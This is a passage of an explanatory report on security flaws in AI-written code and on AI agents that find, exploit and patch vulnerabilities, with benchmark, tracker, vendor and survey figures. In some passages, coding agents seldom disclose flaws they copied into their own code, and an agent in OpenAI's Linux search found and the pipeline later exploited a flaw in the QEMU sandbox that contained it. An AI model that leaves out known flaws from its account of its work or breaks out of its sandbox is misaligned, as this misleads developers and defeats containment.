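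All five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse in the insecure version. Their share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 91.0% to 42.0%.

The effect was much smaller when the agent did not need to consult the other code. In 96 tasks that asked for a new, independent web application, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

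If the shop's order page lacks an ownership check, an agent that uses it as a model for the invoice page may leave out the check too, giving the next agent two bad examples. Sun and colleagues did not test a series of changes like this, but in their web tasks, the harm increased with the number of insecure examples in the surrounding code. This gives teams a reason to fix old flaws before giving agents new work.

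### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

*Vibe Security Radar*, a tracker run by Georgia Tech's SSLab security laboratory, counts flaws that reached released software. By 24 March 2026, it had found 78 published vulnerabilities linked to AI tools, 43 of them rated high or critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the tracker counted 6 in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

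Vibe Security Radar starts from the public fix for a vulnerability and works back to the commit that introduced the faulty lines. It then looks for traces of an AI tool, such as Claude Code's co-author line, and has a language model judge whether that commit caused the flaw. Like other counts based on such traces, it misses closed-source software and AI-written code that isn't labeled as such.

The laboratory linked 0.17% of the 46,831 security advisories it scanned to AI, but only 24% of the advisories came with a fix it could trace. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, the laboratory's Hanqing Zhao calls the count a lower bound and estimates that the true number is 5 to 10 times higher. Zhao extrapolates from projects that may be unusual, such as OpenClaw. OpenClaw seemed heavily vibe-coded and had more than 300 advisories, but only about 20 cases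 had clear signs of AI.

The rise in published vulnerabilities from January to March doesn't show that AI-written code was getting worse. Agents were writing more code, and researchers may have found more flaws by searching popular new projects such as OpenClaw more closely.

Some published vulnerabilities don't exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the software company JFrog checked 55 entries from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them, all of which had reached the US government's official database. Georgia Tech's tracker should exclude most fake entries because it works back from real fixes, but a simple count of database entries would include them.

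### Flaws per line, per change and in total

The same team can look safer or more dangerous depending on the measure. In this invented example, a team starts to use agents more heavily:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Changes merged | 500 | 1,000 |
| New flaws | 50 | 120 |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Flaws per 100 changes | 10 | 12 |

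The code agents write now has fewer security flaws per line, but each change is larger and contains more flaws on average. The total number of flaws to repair has more than doubled.

In Veracode's results, the share of tasks with a flaw fell from 44% in July to 38% in October. If real code had improved by the same proportion, an increase of over 16% in the amount of code the models wrote would still have raised the total number of flaws.

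In SWE-chat, vibe-coded commits had by far the most flaws per line, but they added so few lines that they can account for at most about a fifth of all new flaws. If vibe coding keeps growing, their share of new flaws will probably grow too.

The percentage of changes with flaws can also mislead, because a single change can contain many flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran Semgrep on 675 pull requests and found new warnings in 104 of them (15.4%). There were 853 warnings altogether, or about eight per affected pull request. The pull requests all concerned security, so the 15.4% may not apply to ordinary changes.

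### Security instructions and a second look

Asking for secure code often helps. Wu and colleagues retested four of the six agents, adding one sentence to each task that asked for code that was both secure and functional.

| Model | Working and secure without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
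| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder only slightly reduced the amount of working code, but most tasks remained unsolved. It made almost no difference to flaws that expose sensitive information, presumably because a general request for security doesn't specify which information is sensitive. For the invoice page, telling the agent that customers may see only their own invoices would probably help more.

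Reminding an agent about security can also make its code less likely to work. In the 48-task test with Sonnet 5.5, a security instruction raised the share of secure results from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share of working ones from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share of results that were both secure and working rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%, or about three more runs out of 240.

A reminder also doesn't stop agents from copying flaws. In the C and C++ tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions in insecure surroundings from 42.0% to 68.0%, compared with 100% in secure surroundings. An instruction to follow the project's existing style, which many teams would consider harmless, worsened the results in insecure surroundings for all five models.

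Having agents review their finished code is promising, though the evidence is more limited. Sun and colleagues asked agents whether solutions they had written, all containing the copied flaw, had any bugs. The agents named the right flaw in 69.9% of cases. Even if every flaw they named were repaired correctly, about three in ten would remain. Sun and colleagues didn't ask for repairs, and they asked only about flawed code, so the result gives no false-positive rate.

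*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* proposes a method in which the model evaluates its own code. The finished code was both working and secure in 93.3% of runs, compared with 87.9% for Claude Code given a security instruction.

A different model might catch more security flaws than the one that wrote the code. In the 450-task benchmark, 44.0% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the six agents, while the best single agent solved 25.1%. This only shows that the agents fail on different tasks, since a reviewer would still have to recognise which version was secure.

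Developers usually have to ask for the review. When their code contained the copied flaw, Claude Opus 5.5 included an unprompted warning about it in its closing message 11.8% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

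## AI tools that find and repair flaws

The shop's invoice page passes its test despite lacking an ownership check, and the agent that wrote the page will probably not mention the flaw. A team can look for such flaws with static analysis or with AI code review, in which a language model comments on a proposed change. The team can also use a vulnerability-finding agent, which searches a whole project, tries attacks on a running copy and often drafts a repair.

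### How a scanner and an agent search

A static analysis tool breaks source code into parts, such as functions and variables, and applies rules that people have written. A simple rule flags every use of a risky command. A more complex rule traces data through the program and warns if, for example, a visitor's text reaches a database command without a parameterised query. This works well for SQL injection because the unsafe path from input to database looks much the same in a shop's software as in a hospital's.

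The invoice page lacks a check that the shop's own policy requires, but it contains no dangerous route. Programmers call this a business logic flaw because the code breaks a rule of the business rather than a general rule of safe programming. The same code would be correct on an internal page where any accountant may open any invoice, so a scanner that flagged every lookup without an ownership check would produce many false alarms. The shop could write its own scanner rule, but only after someone had thought of the danger.

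An agent can work out part of the policy from the project. It might notice that each invoice record names a customer, and that the order page checks that the visitor is that customer while the invoice page doesn't. This suggests that one customer may be able to read another's invoice. To test this, the agent runs the shop in an isolated environment, creates two customer accounts, and requests the first customer's invoice while logged in as the second. If the invoice appears, the agent has confirmed the flaw and can give the team a test that reproduces it.

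OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a tool that builds a description of the likely threats to each project and uses it instead of generic rules. The tool ranks likely flaws, then tries to reproduce each one in a clean container before a person reviews it. According to OpenAI, a first scan can take several hours, or several days for a large project.

Static analysis is still useful because it is fast and cheap, checks every line, and gives the same result each time. An agent may skip a file or reach a different conclusion on a second run. OpenAI combines the two in its own security work by giving agents access to existing scanners, including Semgrep.

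### From a suspicion to a release

The table shows what each kind of tool typically does after a flaw is found, and what it leaves to people.

| Step | Static analysis | AI code review | Vulnerability-finding agent | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Matches code against rules | Reads a proposed change | Searches the whole project | Stating who may do what |
| Confirmation | None | Usually reasoning alone | Reproduces the flaw in an isolated copy | Cases that the agent can't run |
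| Ranking | A fixed severity for each rule | The model's estimate | An estimate, plus whether the attack worked | Deciding what matters most to the business |
| Repair | Sometimes a standard fix | A suggested edit | A draft patch | Approving the change |
| Testing | A second scan | Comments on the tests | Repeats the attack and runs the project's tests | Judging whether the new behaviour is right |
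| Release | None | None | Can help to retest the released fix | Releasing it and telling users |

The invoice flaw shows why people still matter at the later steps. An agent might rank it low because each request exposes only one invoice, while the shop's owner would rank it first because invoices show home addresses. The agent might then repair the page so that only the customer the invoice belongs to can open it. The two-customer test would pass, but the shop's support staff could no longer open invoices when customers call. The project's tests would catch this only if somebody had written one for support staff.

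OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint in which more than 250 people worked to find and repair flaws across over 100 areas of the company's own services. Agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% at runtime. After that check, the false-positive rate was 0.81%, presumably the share of reproduced findings that were not real flaws. Codex wrote all the repairs, and OpenAI later rolled back 0.53% of them.

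Out of 1,000 findings, agents would reproduce about 195, and one or two of those would be wrong. Some of the other 805 would be false alarms, but a test can also fail because a service or setting is missing from the isolated copy, and OpenAI had to work through such problems before it could tell the two apart. OpenAI does not say how many real flaws remained among the 805. The 0.53% is also a narrow measure of quality, because a team rolls back a repair that breaks something but may never notice one that leaves part of the flaw open.

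Ranking the flaws needed the most correction. Early severity labels were too broad and changed with the wording of the agents' instructions, so people recorded which priorities they expected and why, and spot-checked the results.

### What the main systems have found

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, was an early public test of this work. In the August 2025 final, automated systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. The newer programmes search for flaws that nobody planted.

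OpenAI introduced Codex Security in October 2025 under the name Aardvark (*Introducing Aardvark*) and has since published results from its beta test. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a separate search for flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers Claude Security, a product that companies run on their own code, and a scan of open-source software with the model Claude Mythos Preview.

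Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* reports on Big Sleep, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes CodeMender. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* covers another tool for finding flaws, from Google's Mandiant.

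| System | Code examined | Findings | Confirmed | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Security, beta test | 1.2 million commits in 30 days | 792 critical, 10,561 high-severity | — | — |
| OpenAI's Linux search, November 2026 | 2.8 million lines | — | 1,724 reproduced, 948 of them with an attack that gives full control | Draft patches for the 948 |
| Project Glasswing, May 2026 | Over 1,000 open-source projects | 23,019 | 90.6% of 1,752 checked | 75 of 530 serious flaws reported |
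| Claude Security, May 2026 | Customers' own code | — | — | Over 2,100 in three weeks |
| Big Sleep, 2025 | Mostly open-source projects | 20 in the first batch | — | — |
| CodeMender, October 2025 | Projects of up to 4.5 million lines | — | — | 72 contributed to open-source projects in six months |
| Mandiant's tool, 2026 | Tens of millions of lines in ten months | Tens of thousands | Over 100 high-severity flaws in one two-day investigation | — |

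Anthropic's 90.6% confirmation rate is the best supported, because six outside security firms did most of the checking. But it covers only 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose them. If the firms started with the most convincing reports, a smaller share of the rest would be real. The checkers confirmed 1,587 flaws but rated only 1,094 of them high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of about three in ten.

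Codex Security's figures show much less about accuracy. It produced roughly one critical or high-severity finding per 106 commits, and OpenAI presents the low rate of critical findings as a sign that the tool bothers reviewers very little. But a tool that missed most flaws would also have a low rate. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, false positives fell by more than half over repeated scans of the same projects, which could mean a fall from 80% to below 40% or from 8% to below 4%.

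Vendors rarely report how many flaws their tools miss, since that requires a list of flaws from another source. Dnsmasq, a program that many small networks use to look up internet addresses, provides one small hint. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Codex flagged patterns matching four of six dnsmasq vulnerabilities that later received official numbers.

The flaws found in the Linux search are unusually well confirmed, because the agents built working attacks. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how scout agents chose promising parts of the code, analyst agents looked for suspicious logic, and other agents tried to reproduce each flaw in a virtual machine. The 948 attacks let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (OpenNET, 2026) adds that the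 attacks worked on typical Linux systems with the standard protections on, but only 21 worked in the hardened environment of a Google hacking contest. A flaw's severity therefore depends partly on where the software runs.

OpenAI put the model costs of the search at $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per working attack and $700 per reproduced flaw. OpenNET compares this with contest prizes of $20,000 to $70,000 for similar attacks. The real saving is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the $1.2 million covers API use but not the human work of checking every attack and patch, while prizes also have to reward contestants for their unsuccessful work. The search covered only the 7% of the kernel's code that the agents had picked as most promising, so the cost per flaw would probably be higher in the rest.

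Leong writes that OpenAI "found and fixed" the Linux flaws, but also describes the patches as candidates for human review. A draft patch does not protect users until the project accepts it, so OpenAI's 948 drafts are not comparable to CodeMender's 72 contributed fixes.

The weakest part of Project Glasswing's results is the number of accepted repairs. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck found that maintainers had fixed 202 of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Another 2,096 had reached maintainers but had no confirmed fix, and Anthropic had marked 245 as withdrawn. This means about 8% of the findings that had reached a maintainer were fixed. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about the data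 and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details.

Anthropic withheld descriptions of unrepaired flaws because they would help attackers. It said the number of patches in May was low partly because it had reported most of the flaws only recently and because some projects make repairs without announcing them. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on an overloaded system. Claude Security's users had made far more repairs in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

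### What maintainers receive

Some of the reports that maintainers receive are extremely valuable. OpenSSL is an encryption library that much of the internet relies on, and experts have studied it for decades. The security company AISLE says its AI system was the first to find all twelve vulnerabilities that the project announced in January 2026. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Schneier (2026) agrees with AISLE that this is what AI security research looks like when it works. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw and OpenAI found a 23-year-old one. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier.

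Other reports waste maintainers' time. Anthropic says that open-source maintainers face "a deluge of low-quality, AI-generated bug reports". Anyone can ask a model for flaws in a project and forward the answer within minutes, but a maintainer may need hours to establish that a reported flaw doesn't exist. Project Glasswing therefore reproduces flaws before reporting them, unless a project's maintainers ask for unchecked reports, and OpenAI's programme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, has a security engineer review every finding first. Patch the Planet found hundreds of issues across 19 projects in a five-day sprint that led to dozens of accepted patches, according to SiliconANGLE.

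Better accuracy solves only part of the problem, because maintainers still have to repair the flaws that are correctly reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) makes the same point about OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016 by feeding unusual inputs to programs. Each discovery gives maintainers another repair to write, so Google has begun to supply automated patches with its bug reports.

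Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that Linux maintainers were "completely overwhelmed". Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman removed one driver in response to reports of bugs that AI had found in it. But Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. In November Torvalds, who leads the project, suggested that the flood of AI-prompted patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

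The kernel project has also tightened its rules for people who report security bugs (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*). The changes move some of the work back to these reporters, who must now send their first report alone and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape before sending more. If they leave a maintainer's question unanswered for more than seven days, the project will probably drop the report.

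The new rules treat bugs found with AI as public from the start, because several researchers often find the same one within a day. Whoever reports a bug posts the fix openly so that other people and automated tests can check it, but sends the steps that trigger the bug only to the maintainers. Keeping the bug secret until a fix was ready, as was the older practice, would mainly help anyone else who had already found it.

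### The same ability in an attacker's hands

An agent that confirms a flaw by exploiting it has already done much of an attacker's work. Each of the 948 Linux attacks was evidence for a repair, but would also have been useful to a criminal. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview can write attacks for unknown flaws and for known ones that many users haven't patched. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026 that both OpenAI models had broken into a hardened, simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The tests had safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

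OpenAI argues that defenders have two advantages, direct access to their own code and earlier access to the strongest models. The first doesn't apply to open-source projects, whose code attackers can read as well. The second depends on restricting access to those models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that OpenAI kept access to the scanner limited when it released the command-line program for Codex Security as open source in July.

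Defenders can still find a flaw just before attackers use it. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* reports that Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the SQLite database that, according to Google, only attackers had known about.

Agents that search for flaws also need to be contained. During OpenAI's Linux run, an agent traced repeated crashes to a flaw in QEMU, the program that isolated its test environment. The agent reported the flaw, and the pipeline later produced a working attack on QEMU as well. A team that runs such agents can't assume a virtual machine will contain them, and has good reason to keep credentials and production systems out of their reach.

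### Whether similar models miss the same flaws

If a model left the ownership check out of the invoice page because its training data contained many pages like it, a reviewer built on a similar model might miss the flaw too. Duplicate discoveries give some reason to worry about this. Several people sometimes find the same Linux bug within a day, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two serious PHP vulnerabilities that the security company Wiz found independently of the researchers in OpenAI's programme. If AI-assisted searches find the same flaws, they may also overlook the same ones. The evidence is weak, though, because an easy flaw will turn up repeatedly whoever is looking.

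*Last Secure Code Benchmark* provides a rough measure of how strongly agents' failures are correlated. Each of the six agents it tested failed on roughly three quarters of the tasks or more. If their failures had been independent, all six would have failed on about 24% of the tasks, the product of their failure rates. All six failed on 56.0%, more than twice that share.

The agents' failures therefore overlap heavily, even though they use models from several companies. This is a reason not to treat six AI reviewers as six independent opinions, although the agents here were writing code, not reviewing it. The calculation can't show how much of the overlap comes from similar training, because some tasks are harder than others, and that would produce overlap even among agents with dissimilar training.

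The test by Sun and colleagues, in which agents looked for bugs in their own insecure solutions, is closer to a review. To isolate shared blind spots, researchers would need to give the same code to the model that wrote it, a related model, and an equally capable model from another company. They would also need to include secure code to count false alarms.

Running the program removes one source of shared error. When the second customer requests the first one's invoice, the shop either shows it or refuses, regardless of how the reviewing model assessed the code. But an agent runs that test only if it has identified the flaw as a possibility, and when no page in the shop checks ownership, the code offers few clues. The simplest remedy is again for someone who knows the shop to write down who may see which invoice, so any reviewing model can test the page against that rule.

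## Whether security work keeps pace with AI-written software

For the shop with the faulty invoice page, keeping pace could mean that a tool exists that can find the flaw, that the shop's developers use the tool, or that they fix the page before somebody exploits it. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the next. OpenAI's agents drafted patches for 948 Linux flaws, but a machine remains exposed to each flaw until the kernel project accepts the patch and the machine's owner installs it.

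Suitable tools now exist for many kinds of flaw, but they are weak at catching violations of rules that only the business knows, such as who may open an invoice. Most of the disagreement is about whether people use the tools and fix the flaws.

### A simple model of the backlog

A team's backlog is the number of flaws in its released software that nobody has fixed. Each week it grows by:

> changes × flaws per change × share of flaws that escape the checks − flaws fixed after release

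Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a week, 2% of them contain a flaw, and checks before release catch half of the flaws. Each week ten flaws get through and the team fixes ten older ones, so the backlog stays level until agents triple the number of changes.

| Situation | Flaws written | Caught before release | Escaped | Fixed after release | Backlog growth per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 changes | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
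| 3,000 changes | 60 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 3,000 changes, checks catch 83% | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3,000 changes, repairs triple | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 3,000 changes, a third as many flaws per change | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If nothing else changes, the team has more than 1,000 extra flaws after a year. Better checks or faster repairs would prevent that, but developers would still have to correct 60 flaws a week, up from 20. The team can avoid this extra work only by introducing fewer flaws. If the checks wrongly flag 5% of harmless changes, the team also has to look into 147 false alarms a week, up from 49.

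The model counts all flaws equally, although attackers use very few of them. It also includes flaws that nobody has discovered yet. If an agent finds 500 flaws in old code, the team's list of open flaws grows by 500, but the software is no less safe than before. A growing list can therefore be a sign of better searching, and much of the evidence from 2026 concerns such lists.

### How much more code there is

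Most teams report much smaller increases than the invented team's. Black Duck, which sells code-security tools, had the research firm UserEvidence survey 831 software engineers and operations professionals in March 2026. Just over half (53%) said that AI had increased their code volume by more than 25% in the past year, and 11% reported an increase of more than 50%. If the invented team made 25% more changes, its backlog would grow by only 2.5 flaws a week, and checks that caught 60% of flaws would stop the growth.

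The survey measured code volume, though, and that volume may have grown faster since March. Judging from Veracode's tests, flaws per change may be falling slowly, and this decline would offset some of the growth.

AI tools also add work that a count of changes doesn't include. The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. According to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), 60% said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside packages their software depends on, and 16% said the opposite. Each package can bring in others, which teams review only about half the time. A change that adds a package may therefore commit the team to years of updates.

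### What companies say they check

Several other surveys asked about controls or incidents. IT Brief New Zealand's *AI coding speeds up, but security teams fall behind* (2026) covers one by the security company ProjectDiscovery. Kelly's *Agents have hit the mainstream in software engineering* (2026) covers one by the software-delivery company Harness. The security company Aikido published its own survey in *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026).

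| Survey | Sponsor's interest | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Duck | Sells code-security tools | 831 engineers and operations professionals | AI coding tools are formally approved, centrally managed and actively monitored | 30% |
| Linux Foundation | Sponsors include ActiveState, which sells managed open-source packages | 308 people working on security | They ship code faster than security review can keep up | 58% |
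| ProjectDiscovery | Sells vulnerability scanning | 200 security practitioners and leaders | Keeping up with the volume of code is getting harder | 62% |
| Harness | Sells software-delivery tools | Engineering teams | An "agent-related security event" in the past year | 87% |
| Aikido | Sells code-security tools | 450 security leaders, developers and security engineers | A serious incident linked to AI code | 1 in 5 |

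Much of the difference between the last two rows comes from their wording. A "security event" could be anything from a blocked command to a stolen key, while a serious incident is presumably rarer. Neither figure is a rate per project or per agent, so a large company with thousands of agents counts the same as a small one.

Black Duck's 30% does not include every company with controls. Another 44% had approval policies but limited monitoring, which leaves about a quarter with informal guidelines or less. The question was also about how companies manage the tools, not whether anyone reviews the code, so a company could approve and monitor every coding agent and still release the invoice page.

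The Linux Foundation and ProjectDiscovery results address pace more directly, but they record the impressions of security professionals, not how much code is released without review. Many security teams would probably have reported falling behind before coding agents arrived, so a single survey can't show how much of the strain is new.

Respondents' confidence is an even weaker guide. In the Harness survey, 77% were confident they had a complete inventory of their agents, tool servers and models, but only 44% could verify it. Those who considered their agents secure end to end reported security events at almost the same rate as everyone else (88%). *Survey surfaces depth of DevSecOps crisis in the age of AI* reports that nearly three quarters of respondents rated their organisation's application security as highly mature or advanced, yet only 9% said they fix more than 90% of vulnerabilities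 within 90 days.

People still do much of the checking. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety*, reports that a third of security chiefs rely on manual code review before launch. In Black Duck's survey, 52% named manual review as a bottleneck for AI-generated code and 51% named security testing. Bottlenecks slow delivery, and teams create a security risk if they skip review to shorten the wait. But a bottleneck may also mean that the control is working, because code is waiting for a reviewer instead of being released unchecked.

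Automation doesn't necessarily reduce reviewers' work. The Linux Foundation reports that false positives from scanning tools increase workloads by 30%. Buyers are also cautious about AI features in security products. Forrester's *The Future Of AppSec May Be Autonomous* identifies lack of trust as the biggest barrier to using them, partly because the features need access to private code or recommend changes that could affect live systems. Forrester based this on what 31 vendors said about their customers' doubts.

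### How long repairs take

Estimates of how long it takes to patch software flaws differ by about a factor of two. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches, gives a median of 43 days, up from 32. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have used and 107 days for others. The credit-rating company Moody's based those figures on data from the security-ratings company Bitsight. The two reports use different data and may measure from different starting points, so the difference between them doesn't show that patching slowed down.

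Moody's used data from February 2026 on flaws published over the previous two years. Its median repair times therefore predate most of this year's surge in AI-found flaws, and repair times may have changed since.

The number of repairs has grown as well. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* reports, from Verizon's data on over 13,000 organisations, that the volume of flaws to handle grew eightfold in three years, while unrepaired cases of flaws that attackers were known to use rose sixfold, from 31 million in 2022 to about 184 million. (The same flaw on two machines presumably counts as two cases.) If both figures cover the same flaws, organisations repaired a larger share than before but still left far more unrepaired.

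*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, in which 86% to 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws were at least 90 days old. The data show that firms leave some serious flaws open for a long time, but firms may still fix most flaws quickly, because the percentage excludes flaws that have been fixed. For example, a team that discovers 100 flaws a month, fixes 95 at once and never fixes the other five will have 120 open flaws after two years, and 105 of them, or 88%, will be more than three months old.

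Vendors have fixed flaws in their coding agents at very different speeds. Within the month, Anthropic fixed the plugin flaw that AIR reported, while GitHub Copilot had no known fix more than three months later. Nearly all of Cline's delay came before anyone acted on Khan's report; removing the vulnerable pipelines then took less than half an hour.

Teams also postpone fixes on purpose. In the Linux Foundation survey, the most common reason was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by a lack of time (22%). Abby Kearns, who wrote OpenSSF's article and runs ActiveState, concludes that more scanning won't help much if teams have a backlog because patching feels risky. Kearns recommends getting packages from a vetted source, which is close to what ActiveState sells, but the point about scanning also follows from the model, because finding a flaw doesn't reduce the backlog until someone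 fixes it.

Making someone responsible for AI threats seems to help teams fix alerts sooner. Only 30% of teams have a dedicated security team or role for these threats. Of those, 43% fix most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the rest. The first group may also have more money and staff, which could explain the difference.

Volunteers can't easily create such a role. In another Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Their capacity to fix problems could therefore shrink as the number of reports grows.

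### Whether attackers get there first

Far more flaws are becoming public. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly security update covered a record 206 vulnerabilities in June 2026 and then 622 in July. These numbers can be read as progress, because Microsoft has fixed the flaws, or as backlog, because its customers still have to install the updates.

Attackers have exploited far fewer vulnerabilities than companies have published. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of real attacks in the first half of 2026. This was equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier, which implies that about 35,000 were published in those six months.

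Flaws found with AI were no more likely to be used in attacks than other flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 126 of the more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing had led to published vulnerability identifiers, and attackers had used one. These shares may rise, because most of the AI-found flaws are recent and attackers sometimes take years to use one.

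The speed of attacks is more worrying. The median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The share of flaws that attackers had exploited by the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%, so the speed-up didn't come from more attacks on unpublished flaws.

*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports a much longer median of 272 days, based on 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The catalogue began in 2021, so a flaw published in 2015 has a gap of at least six years between publication and listing, even if attackers used it within a week. VulnCheck's figure is therefore the better guide to how quickly attackers now exploit flaws, though Heaton's analysis is a reminder that old, unpatched flaws stay dangerous.

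VulnCheck's median of 80 days and Moody's median of 87 describe different sets of flaws, so the gap between them doesn't show that defenders are a week too slow. Any one company's safety also depends on whether it patched a particular machine before someone attacked it. The distribution of attack times is more informative. Attackers used about 200 of the 495 flaws, or 40%, within 31 days of publication. A company that cut its typical repair time from 87 days to 30 would be better protected against the other 60%, but often still too late for the 40%. Attackers used 23% of the flaws by publication day, too early for any patching schedule, and only limits on what an intruder can reach would help against those.

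VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concludes that the strongest AI models currently help defenders more than attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. These conclusions are compatible because attacks can speed up while defenders gain more.

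Part of the defenders' advantage is temporary. According to Poireault's article on Moody's, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that freely downloadable models are four to seven months behind the leading ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten. Defenders with early access to a leading model therefore have roughly 120 to 210 days before attackers can download a comparable one. Moody's median time to patch flaws without known attacks is 107 days, so companies would patch about half of them before then and leave many of the rest open.

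### The November 2026 outages

Faster patching also carries risks. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency. In the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that the US government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

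Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on security patches. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and an alert in October led to urgent updates. Clayton told Fox News that after the patching, some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The NSA said only that its internal network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts can be true, since installing patches is a routine part of maintenance.

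The evidence on the banks is less direct. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the outages at the banks and the NSA. JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun to install over the summer. It didn't say whether the fix was for security, but said that AI and agents were not the cause.

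These outages are evidence about how software is repaired rather than about the code AI writes. PHP is decades old, and people wrote most of it. The NSA would have faced the same patches even if no developer had ever used a coding agent. AI brought more old flaws to light at once. In the same week, US authorities urged organisations to patch a Java flaw that the startup Calif had found with AI.

The outages also show why increasing the last term of the model carries risk. OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of the repairs from its security sprint. If a similar share of the invented team's fixes broke something, ten fixes a week would cause a problem about every 19 weeks, and 30 fixes a week would cause one about every six weeks. Less testing would raise the rate further. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports warnings from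 former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

Hiring helps only to a limited extent. Forlini reports that Bank of America added 1,000 contractors to 3,000 of its own staff to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. The contractors increased the number of people by a third, far short of the tripling in the invented example, and few organisations could afford even that.

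### Willison's predicted disaster

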